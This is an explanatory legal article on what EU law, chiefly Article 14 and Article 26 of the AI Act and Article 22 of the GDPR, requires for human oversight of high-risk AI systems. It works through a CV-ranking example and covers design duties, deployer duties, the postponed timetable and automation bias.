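# Human oversight of AI systems under EU law: the legal duties and whether they can be met

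## What does EU law mean by human oversight, and which laws require it?

In European Union law, human oversight means that people supervise an AI system while it is in use and can understand it, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The most detailed duty is in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Older or narrower duties are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in laws on policing, passenger data, platform work and machinery.

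Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks CVs. A retailer buys it, advertises for a store manager and receives 600 applications. The program compares each CV with the job description, scores it from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. A recruiter at the retailer reads the list, which she can reorder, and invites ten applicants to interview. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk AI.

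The software company is the provider because it developed the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the overseer if the retailer has assigned them that role. The 600 applicants are the affected persons. They have no contract with the provider, and most will never see their score. A retailer that built a ranking program for its own use would be both provider and deployer and have both sets of duties.

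### What oversight should catch, and whom it protects

The program can fail the applicants in three ways. It can make an error (a wrong output), such as ranking a strong candidate 340th because it overlooked a qualification. It can be biased, producing a pattern of worse outcomes for a group, such as women or people with disabilities. It can also behave in a way nobody foresaw, such as taking twenty points off every CV with a two-column layout after an update. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; the "AI Omnibus" from here on) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble lists poor accuracy, bias and unpredictable behaviour among the risks inherent to AI, along with poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

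These problems are quite different for the person overseeing the system. A recruiter who reads the CV has a fair chance of spotting the missed qualification. Bias is harder to spot, because each low score may look defensible by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares outcomes across hundreds of applicants. The recruiter has no list of warning signs to check for unforeseen behaviour. Opacity makes all these problems worse. The European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a given result, and so to tell whether a job applicant suffered an unfair disadvantage.

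As for what the law protects, Article 14 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In hiring, the fundamental rights at stake are mainly non-discrimination and data protection. Health and safety seldom come into it, though they can: an AI system that tests the eyesight of would-be airline pilots is a recruitment tool too. The GDPR adds the "legitimate interests" of the person whom an automated decision affects. For a rejected applicant these might include having a mistaken fact corrected, or having somebody listen to an explanation for a gap in employment. (The GDPR also uses "legitimate interests" for one of the grounds on which an organisation may process data. That is a separate matter.)

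### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop takes part in every decision, while a person on the loop watches the system and steps in when needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn this loose metaphor into a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the human. If it would not, the human was in the loop and worked as a gate. If it would produce one by default, and the human could only have blocked or changed the result, the human was on the loop and worked as a switch. They point to a well-known scale of automation levels on which the computer, at level 5, carries out a suggestion if a human approves, while at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. On that scale, the step from 5 to 6 is one more increment of machine authority, but under the causal test it moves the human from in the loop to on the loop.

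At the retailer, the recruiter is in the loop if no rejection goes out until the recruiter confirms it. The recruiter is on the loop if the program rejects everyone below 50 points overnight and the recruiter can reverse a rejection before the emails go out.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers usually read this as a demand for a person in the loop, because a decision is no longer solely automated once a person takes a real part in making it. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, which presupposes a person on the loop, who supervises the system and can interrupt it. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who clicks "approve" 600 times without reading.

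That last point seems right, but the Act doesn't fit the taxonomy neatly. Baum and Laux say that they are not explaining the Act's own terms, and parts of Article 14 plainly describe a gate. The article covers systems that supply recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must as a rule separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Saying that the GDPR requires a gate and the AI Act a switch is therefore only a useful first approximation.

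The recruiter holds both positions, picking the ten interviewees and watching for signs that the program has gone wrong. Baum and Laux call this role duality and treat it as a design problem, since a person who works through the program's list all day can lose the distance needed to judge it. One of their remedies is a second layer of oversight, in which someone else reviews the overall pattern of decisions. A monthly count of who got an interview comes too late for applicants the retailer has already rejected, but it can reveal a bias that isn't visible in any single file.

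### Which systems are high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a system can enter that class by two routes.

The first depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws on such things as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The AI Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now counts only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, so a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify.

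The second route runs through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area only the listed uses count. Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates are both on the list.

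Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category. A provider can claim the exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. The provider decides whether the system qualifies, and must document that assessment and register the system. The exemption is never available for systems that carry out profiling, which is roughly the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A program that scores people's suitability for a job very likely counts as profiling.

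A program that only advises a human decision-maker can still be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, put out for consultation in May 2026. Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, and having a human in the process does not change that purpose. Human involvement can matter only as evidence about the task, for instance that it really is preparatory. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to take part.

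One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the retailer's program: a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could push down candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. Appreciable influence on the decision is enough, even if the tool doesn't settle who gets the job. The Commission does not class as high-risk a tool that converts CVs from one file format to another, or one that drafts a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has fixed. If the drafting tool chooses the required qualifications itself, it becomes high-risk. A provider can't avoid the classification by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately, because the Commission would assess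 the combination as a whole, including "agentic" set-ups in which several AI components act on one another's results.

The guidelines are a draft and do not bind the courts, but the alternative to their position on human involvement would be close to absurd. If a recruiter's involvement took the program out of the high-risk class, it would also remove the duty to ensure that the recruiter can supervise the program.

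### The laws side by side

The table sets out the main duties. A "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, here the retailer. A directive, unlike a regulation, takes effect through national laws, so the date listed for a directive is the deadline for passing those laws.

| Instrument | Who bears the duty | What the human must be able to do | Date of application |
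|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand and monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, stop it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Carry out that oversight with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controllers | Intervene in a solely automated decision, hear the person's view and reconsider | 25 May 2018 |
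| Law Enforcement Directive (EU) 2016/680, Article 11 | Police and criminal justice authorities | Intervene in a solely automated decision that harms a person | 6 May 2018 |
| Passenger Name Record Directive (EU) 2016/681 | National units that screen air passengers | Review each automated match individually before other authorities act on it | 25 May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 | Digital labour platforms | Evaluate and override automated decisions; personally decide on suspending or closing an account | 2 December 2026 |
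| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Manufacturers | Correct a self-learning machine at any time so that it stays safe | 20 January 2027; further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 8 obliges the parties to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, tailored to context and risk, but does not mention a human overseer. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In June the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force. Ratification changes nothing for the retailer, because under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision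 (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) the EU will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

### The timetable, and the systems that escape it

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of technical standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices (since February 2025) and most transparency duties (since August 2026). But in December 2026 neither the provider of the CV program nor the retailer has an oversight duty under the AI Act yet, though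 the GDPR already binds the retailer. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said consultations had revealed problems that could jeopardise the start of key provisions. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union gave more specific reasons in the preamble to the final text: standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and keeping to August 2026 would have raised costs without justification. The Commission was partly to blame, because it missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its own classification guidelines, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after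 delays* recounts. More than 110 European businesses also lobbied for a two-year pause.

The postponement may keep some high-risk systems outside the Act even after it ends. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble to the AI Omnibus applies this rule per "type and model", so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no final deadline for systems that private companies use.

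In April 2026, while the law was still under negotiation, Soares (2026) reported objections to the rule in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for rushing their riskiest systems to market. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of hiring software, saying that a system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and criticises the legislators for delaying them without fixing them.

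The 2024 Act already contained the exemption, and the AI Omnibus widened it by giving providers more time to qualify. The official reasons support a delay until December 2027, because the standards are late and companies cannot follow guidance that does not exist. They give much weaker support for an exemption with no end date, since late standards do not explain why the same program should still be exempt in 2035.

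Under this rule, if the software company sells its program to one customer in November 2027, the retailer could buy the same version in 2029 and neither the company nor the retailer would owe the Act's oversight duties, because Article 111(2) covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. Much then depends on what counts as a significant change. One sentence in the preamble refers to a design that "remains unchanged" and another to "any significant change", and most software updates fall between the two. A provider that retrains its ranking model every few months may lose the exemption quickly. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason not to change the design, even where a redesign would remove a known bias.

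## What must the maker of a high-risk system build in?

A recruiter can supervise the CV program only if the software company has made that possible before selling it. Article 14(1) of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The July 2026 amendments postponed the article, but the European Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to its wording. The article does not specify how well an overseer must perform for oversight to count as effective.

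Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misuse can occur without bad intent, for example if the retailer buys a program tested on applications for shop-floor jobs and uses it on candidates for finance director. A busy recruiter might also invite the program's top ten candidates to interview without opening any CVs, and the provider would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

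Providers have little official guidance on how to meet these requirements. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification leave the requirements to separate, later guidelines. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers makers of hiring software a more concrete checklist, written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 items and 488 questions. The checklist has no legal force, and a provider could answer every question and still sell a program that nobody can supervise. But the questions show what the Act's abstract wording means in practice.

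Under Article 14(3), the provider chooses the oversight measures, which may be of either or both of two types. The provider can build a measure into the system, for example by making the program hold back a shortlist until the recruiter has opened some of the lower-ranked CVs. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person read twenty randomly chosen rejected CVs a month.

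Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, see it as a weakness that the provider makes most of the choices while the deployer knows the context. The software company may not know that many of the retailer's best store managers hold a regional trade certificate that the program doesn't recognise. The Act does not oblige the two companies to talk before first use, though the provider must monitor its product after sale and can learn from customers then. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, add that the provider need only give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer. They think a reasonable guess would meet this requirement and that the provider has no duty to investigate.

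### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the overseer to do. Corrêa and colleagues sort the list into two groups, understanding the system and acting on that understanding.

The overseer must first be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". For the CV program, the recruiter needs to know which jobs, languages and CV formats the provider tested it on, and how well it performed on each. They also need to see patterns across applicants. For example, a chart of average scores by CV layout before and after each update would expose the two-column fault at once. A manual that gives a single accuracy figure would not be enough, and neither would a screen that shows only one vacancy at a time. Punzi and colleagues also ask which anomalies the system reports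 to the overseer and how. This matters because a recruiter with 600 applications won't go looking for them.

The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, but need not be free of it. Article 14(1) demands a system that people can effectively oversee, and a login-page notice reminding recruiters that AI can make mistakes would add little to that, because users soon stop noticing it. Punzi and colleagues ask about design choices, such as showing several alternative outputs or having the program abstain when it is unsure. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that deployers might want overseers to form their own view before they see the system's output. The retailer can adopt this sensible practice only if the provider has designed the program so that scores can be hidden until the recruiter has read the CV.

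The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose one applicant scores 71 and another 69. If the program can't reliably tell them apart, it should show them as tied. The recruiter should also be able to see which parts of each CV raised or lowered the score. A bare number isn't enough, and neither is a fluent explanation that a language model writes afterwards, if it doesn't match how the program computed the score. Such an explanation is probably worse than a bare number, because the recruiter feels informed. Griesel and Matschak relay the term "ersatz understanding" for this false sense of understanding. They also point out that the article refers to the interpretation tools "available" but doesn't require the provider to use the best of them.

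Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter should be able to fill a vacancy without the program, move the applicant in 340th place to the top, and correct for the qualification the program overlooked. "Any particular situation" is broad, so a program that allowed changes only for a fixed set of reasons would not comply. Nor would one that let the recruiter reorder the list but restored the old order at the next refresh. Reversal also has to come in time, and the recruiter can't reverse much if the program emails rejections as soon as it produces them.

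Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The meaning of this is fairly obvious for a machine with moving parts. For the CV program, a safe state would be one in which no further rejections go out and the applicants not yet scored wait for a person to read their files. The button must stop the overnight run on the server, not just close the recruiter's window. The state would also be unsafe if the program stopped after 350 applications and put the other 250 at the bottom of the list with a score of zero.

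The list does not include having enough time. Spending two minutes on each of 600 CVs takes twenty hours, so a recruiter who has one afternoon will not use most of these abilities, however well the provider has designed the system. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not requiring that overseers have enough time. The provider can make checking quicker, for instance by placing the original CV next to the score, but only the retailer can give the recruiter more time.

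### How far the duty goes

Several qualifiers soften these demands. One of them, "when technically feasible", applies to the measures that the provider builds in. The test concerns engineering, so on a natural reading a provider can't leave out a feature merely because it costs money. It is less clear whether a provider must build in everything it can. Corrêa and colleagues read the article as giving the provider an option, and the words "either one or both" support that reading. But Article 9(5), which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". A provider that could easily display tied scores as ties should therefore do so, and not just instruct recruiters to treat small differences with caution.

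Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". If the program only ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file, modest measures may be enough. If it rejects everyone below 50 points overnight, the provider should add a holding period before the emails go out and a queue in which the recruiter can review the rejections. Context can also change what the overseer checks. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives the example of a system that decides pay rises, where the overseer checks only that overall results stay within a set level of parity, without intervening in individual decisions. In hiring, that kind of check would miss an applicant whose qualification the program overlooked.

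The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Griesel and Matschak note that the Act doesn't explain these terms, and they doubt that such flexible rules suit high-risk systems. They add that a provider has little room to argue that its product needs only light supervision, because every system under Article 14 is high-risk. None of the abilities seems disproportionate for the CV program, since all five are ordinary software features, except perhaps explaining the scores.

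That exception is a problem for the many providers that build on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues show how little such a provider may know. The model's developer must give regulators detailed documentation on request, but owes the companies that build on the model only a higher-level summary, and it can withhold trade secrets. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary and largely follows the same division. Under Article 25(4) of the Act, the two companies are expected to settle the rest in a written agreement, but a small software firm may lack the bargaining power to get one. The firm is still responsible for the finished product. If it can't find out why the model gives one applicant 71 and another 40, it can't equip a recruiter to interpret those scores, and it should choose a different model or use this one for something less consequential, such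 as extracting dates from CVs.

### What the other requirements leave for the overseer

Article 14(2) directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The recruiter is supposed to deal with what remains after the provider has met those requirements. Griesel and Matschak stress that the requirements are cumulative, so good oversight can't excuse a bad ranking model. They leave open whether a provider that far exceeds the other requirements may do less on oversight, but think any such reduction should be small.

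Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to work out what those remaining risks are. It must identify the risks, reduce them by design, add control measures for risks it cannot eliminate, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training to deployers. The risk left over must be acceptable. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, Article 9 sets no order of priority among these steps, and the order that puts safe design first and user information last comes from technical standards such as EN 18228. But Article 9 comes closer to setting an order than VDE suggests, since control measures address only the risks that design could not remove. Suppose the company's tests show that the program marks down career breaks, and that this hurts mothers. The company must try to fix the model first, and may not ship it unchanged and ask recruiters to watch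 for career breaks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with an AI agent that services loans and proposes freezing accounts, while one person reviews three hundred of its proposals a day. The agent errs when it relies on an attribute it has inferred about the customer, so the remedy belongs at that step, and asking the reviewer to catch the resulting proposals is no substitute.

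Accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 requires, determine how much work the overseer has. If the program seriously misplaces 2% of 600 applicants, the recruiter has 12 mistakes to find. At 20% there are 120, and reading the CVs without the program would be quicker. Robustness matters because the program can change after the sale. Punzi and colleagues warn that an update to the underlying model can make scores inconsistent, so a recruiter who learned in March what a score of 70 means may misread it by June.

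The overseer learns all this from the instructions for use. Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*). The instructions must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the circumstances that may reduce it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. They must also describe the oversight measures, so a measure the provider leaves to the retailer exists only if the instructions describe it.

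Article 12 requires logs that let someone reconstruct afterwards what happened. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a provider can meet this duty and still leave the overseer with nothing useful. A log might show that the program gave applicant 340 a score of 41 points at 02:14. If it doesn't also record which version of the model was running, what the program extracted from the CV and whether a recruiter opened the file, nobody can tell whether the low score was a mistake or whether a person had a real chance to catch it. The paper accepts that Article 12 may not require this much detail, and bases its argument on Article 14.

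### From the expert group to the final text

Griesel and Matschak trace the idea that oversight is one safeguard among several to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the Commission. Besides humans in the loop and on the loop, the group described a human "in command", who oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether and when to use it. It warned that human intervention in every decision cycle would often be neither possible nor desirable. It also thought more extensive testing could make up for weaker oversight.

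The Commission's 2020 White Paper listed possible oversight measures. A person might have to approve an output before it took effect, or review it afterwards. A person might watch the system in operation and be able to switch it off. Designers might build in limits at which the system hands over to a human. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 turned this into a draft Article 14, which required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Nobody, including the people who built it, can fully understand the capacities and limitations of a large neural network.

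The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would have required only sufficient understanding, while the final text requires a proper understanding of the "relevant" capacities and limitations. Parliament also wanted the opening paragraph to make oversight proportionate to risk. The negotiators kept the idea but moved it to paragraph 3.

Parliament shared some of the expert group's doubts about human intervention, and its amendment on the stop button included an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance. The standard example is a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, where switching it off could kill the patient. The negotiators dropped the exception and kept only the requirement of a safe state. Griesel and Matschak find this hard to understand. The damage looks limited, though, because a halt that endangers the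 patient is not a halt in a safe state, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the designer further leeway. The final text contains no general rule that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The main exception is the two-person check on biometric identification in Article 14(5).

### Only a design duty?

Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 14 only tells providers how to design systems or also governs how people then oversee them. The grammar supports the narrower reading, since the subject of paragraphs 1 and 4 is the system and what it must enable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) assigns development and design to the provider under Article 14, and the organisation of oversight to the deployer under Article 26. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also treats the five abilities as design requirements, and finds the deployer's duties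 thin by comparison. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, similarly argues in a commentary chapter, summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), that the provider must build the conditions for effective oversight into the system. Fink groups those conditions into the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment, but a software company controls only some of these.

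Others read Article 14 more broadly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes oversight under the article as a measure that the deployer must implement. Baum and Laux argue that the article requires oversight to be effective, and that a person's mere presence doesn't meet this standard. Corrêa and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the five abilities should guide how overseers do the job, with the aim of preventing discrimination, and that the deployer should identify and test the overseer's tasks before assigning them. They concede that the Act does not expressly require some of what they propose.

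The drafting history supports the narrower reading of who is bound. Parliament proposed that deployers should implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 to the extent they control a system, but the negotiators rejected that wording. If the recruiter has a well-designed program but approves every ranking without reading it, that alone does not put the provider in breach of Article 14, and any complaint against the retailer has to rest on Article 26.

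Yet a provider can't show that people "can" effectively oversee its program without some evidence of how they use it. Suppose that recruiters at fifty customers use the program for a year and almost never change a ranking, even where the program has plainly misread a CV. At one customer, this might only reflect careless recruiters, but at fifty it would suggest that the interface doesn't let an ordinary recruiter see the mistakes. The provider would be responsible for that flaw under either reading.

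## What must the organisation using the system do, and who is liable?

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the retailer's duties as deployer of the CV program. These duties apply to deployers of hiring software from 2 December 2027. The amended text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial mark-up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The retailer must first take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the program according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions limit the program to shop-floor jobs, the retailer may not use it to rank candidates for finance director. If they call for a second person to read twenty rejected CVs a month, the retailer must find that person. It can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to do this.

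It must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A competent recruiter knows both what a good store manager's CV looks like and where the program tends to go wrong. A recruiter with authority can move the applicant in 340th place to the top without asking the head of personnel. "Support" is the vaguest of the four words but may be the most useful. The Act has no rule on how much time overseers must have, and the support requirement could fill that gap, since an employer that schedules one afternoon for twenty hours of reading has hardly supplied the necessary support. No court has yet ruled on this interpretation.

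The other duties concern the program's operation:

- **Input data.** Where the retailer controls what goes into the program, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. The retailer writes the job description and designs the application form, so it answers for a scanner that drops the second page of every CV. The provider answers for the training data.
- **Monitoring.** The retailer must watch how the program performs, following the instructions, and pass relevant findings to the provider.
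- **Suspension.** If it has reason to think that the program may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay.
- **Serious incidents.** It must report these immediately, first to the provider.
- **Logs.** It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
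- **Information.** Before using the program at the workplace, it must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

The Act's definition of "serious incident" includes any malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, so a program that pushes women down the list could trigger both suspension and an incident report. The retailer must suspend use once it has reason to consider that the risk exists, even without proof. But it may never have such a reason if it doesn't compare outcomes for men and women, and the Act leaves the details of monitoring largely to the provider's instructions.

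Six months is also a short time to keep logs. In France, a person has five years from discovering discrimination to sue for compensation. By the time they sue, the retailer may have lawfully deleted the record of who opened the applicant's file. The GDPR's limits on storing personal data are a reason not to keep everything, but they don't prevent an employer from keeping what it needs to defend a claim.

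A deployer can also become a provider without noticing. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or builds an AI agent to sift CVs. It can also happen when the organisation puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies one. If the retailer drops the CV program and has an ordinary office chatbot rank the 600 applicants, it takes on all of a provider's duties for a model it didn't build and can't inspect. These include the design duties in Article 14, which few retailers could meet.

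### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council that buys a CV-screening program to hire a parks manager must therefore carry out the assessment, but a private retailer using the same program does not have to.

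The council must describe the process in which it will use the program, how long and how often the program will be used, which groups it may affect and what harm it may do them. The council must also describe how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the supervisory authority of the results and updates the assessment when circumstances change. The AI Omnibus allows the council to refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may already require.

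In November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, with an explanatory notice, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27, and deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission also sought organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems. Such trials could be valuable because Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight measures. A council can truthfully write that a trained officer reviews every ranking without mentioning that the officer has eleven seconds for each.

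### AI literacy after the AI Omnibus

Article 4 covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they need only "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. To justify the change, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union cited the burden on smaller companies and feedback that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation. Some advice to employers still describes a duty to ensure adequate literacy, including Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November.

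The softer wording does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires them to have the necessary competence and training. But that article does not apply until December 2027. For the next year, a retailer that gives its recruiters a short, general online course on AI has probably met the AI Act's training requirements.

### Does the Act bind the overseer personally?

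The person who oversees an AI system is usually not personally liable under the AI Act. The duties in Article 26 fall on the deployer, and an employee who works with a system under an employer's authority is not the deployer. The Act places no duty on the overseer as such and sets no fine for overseeing badly.

A natural person can nevertheless be a deployer. A self-employed headhunter who buys the CV program and uses it for clients owes every duty in Article 26, and must in effect assign oversight to themselves. The Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes, identify the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. The deployer doesn't need technical control of the system. The opinion column *Etiquetar la IA* (2026) in El Español reads the same guidelines as making a company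 answerable even when a freelancer operates the system on its behalf. The guidelines concern chatbots and deepfakes, but the definition of a deployer is the same throughout the Act. A freelance recruiter who works through the retailer's list on the retailer's terms is therefore probably in the same position as an employee, whereas an agency that itself decides to rank candidates by AI is a deployer.

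An employee who oversees an AI system has duties from sources other than the AI Act. The most important is the employment contract, since the retailer can instruct the recruiter to open every file below 50 points and discipline them if they don't. Safety law also places some duties directly on workers. Professional rules bind doctors, lawyers and auditors whatever software they use, so a radiologist who signs off an AI system's reading is professionally responsible for it. Public servants have duties under the law governing their office. National criminal law applies to everyone, so a person whose gross carelessness causes a death can face prosecution whether or not the AI Act mentions them.

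### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this divides responsibility wrongly. A recruiter who relies too much on the program does so at the retailer's premises and under the retailer's deadlines. Psychological research links the bias to the design of the interface and the information on the screen, which the provider controls. It also links the bias to factors the provider can do little about: tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, the social setting and whether people must answer for their decisions.

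The paper proposes reading Articles 14 and 26 together, which needs no change to the text. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but what counts as necessary competence, training and support should depend on what the overseer has to cope with. If the legislator thought the bias important enough to name, deployers should also have to enable overseers to be aware of it, as far as deployers control its causes. The paper calls this reading possible and plausible, which seems about right. It would be odd if the retailer could satisfy Article 26 with a recruiter who had never heard of automation bias, the one human weakness that Article 14 names.

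They also would not excuse a provider merely for giving a warning notice, since a measure meant to raise awareness must actually raise it. But they add that a provider that fears blame for over-reliance may design the program to cast doubt on its own results, so that overseers correct them too often. This does little harm to the provider, but the retailer loses good candidates whom the program had ranked correctly, and those candidates miss out on the job.

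Proof is the harder problem, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision will rarely show that automation bias produced it. The recruiter might have rejected the applicant ranked 340th after careful thought. Establishing a bias normally takes many decisions, and preferably an experiment, which few litigants could afford to run. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, including what the overseer was told and how quickly they made each decision. Time stamps showing 400 approvals in ten minutes would be strong evidence that nobody read the files, but they would not show why.

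Showing that a bias distorted a decision also requires knowing what the decision would have been without it. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from research on hiring, a provider sets a fairness threshold under which the selection rate for a minority group must be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's 40%, so the program misses the threshold. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in so small a group. EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's threshold, since courts have relied less on statistics than on context. If the provider, employer and court can each have a different right answer, it is hard to prove that the overseer gave too much weight to the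 program's answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that harmonised standards (technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance) refer to current research on how people work with AI. The reference should cover other biases, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement for over-reliance. They doubt that legislators would demand such expensive testing, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as a fallback.

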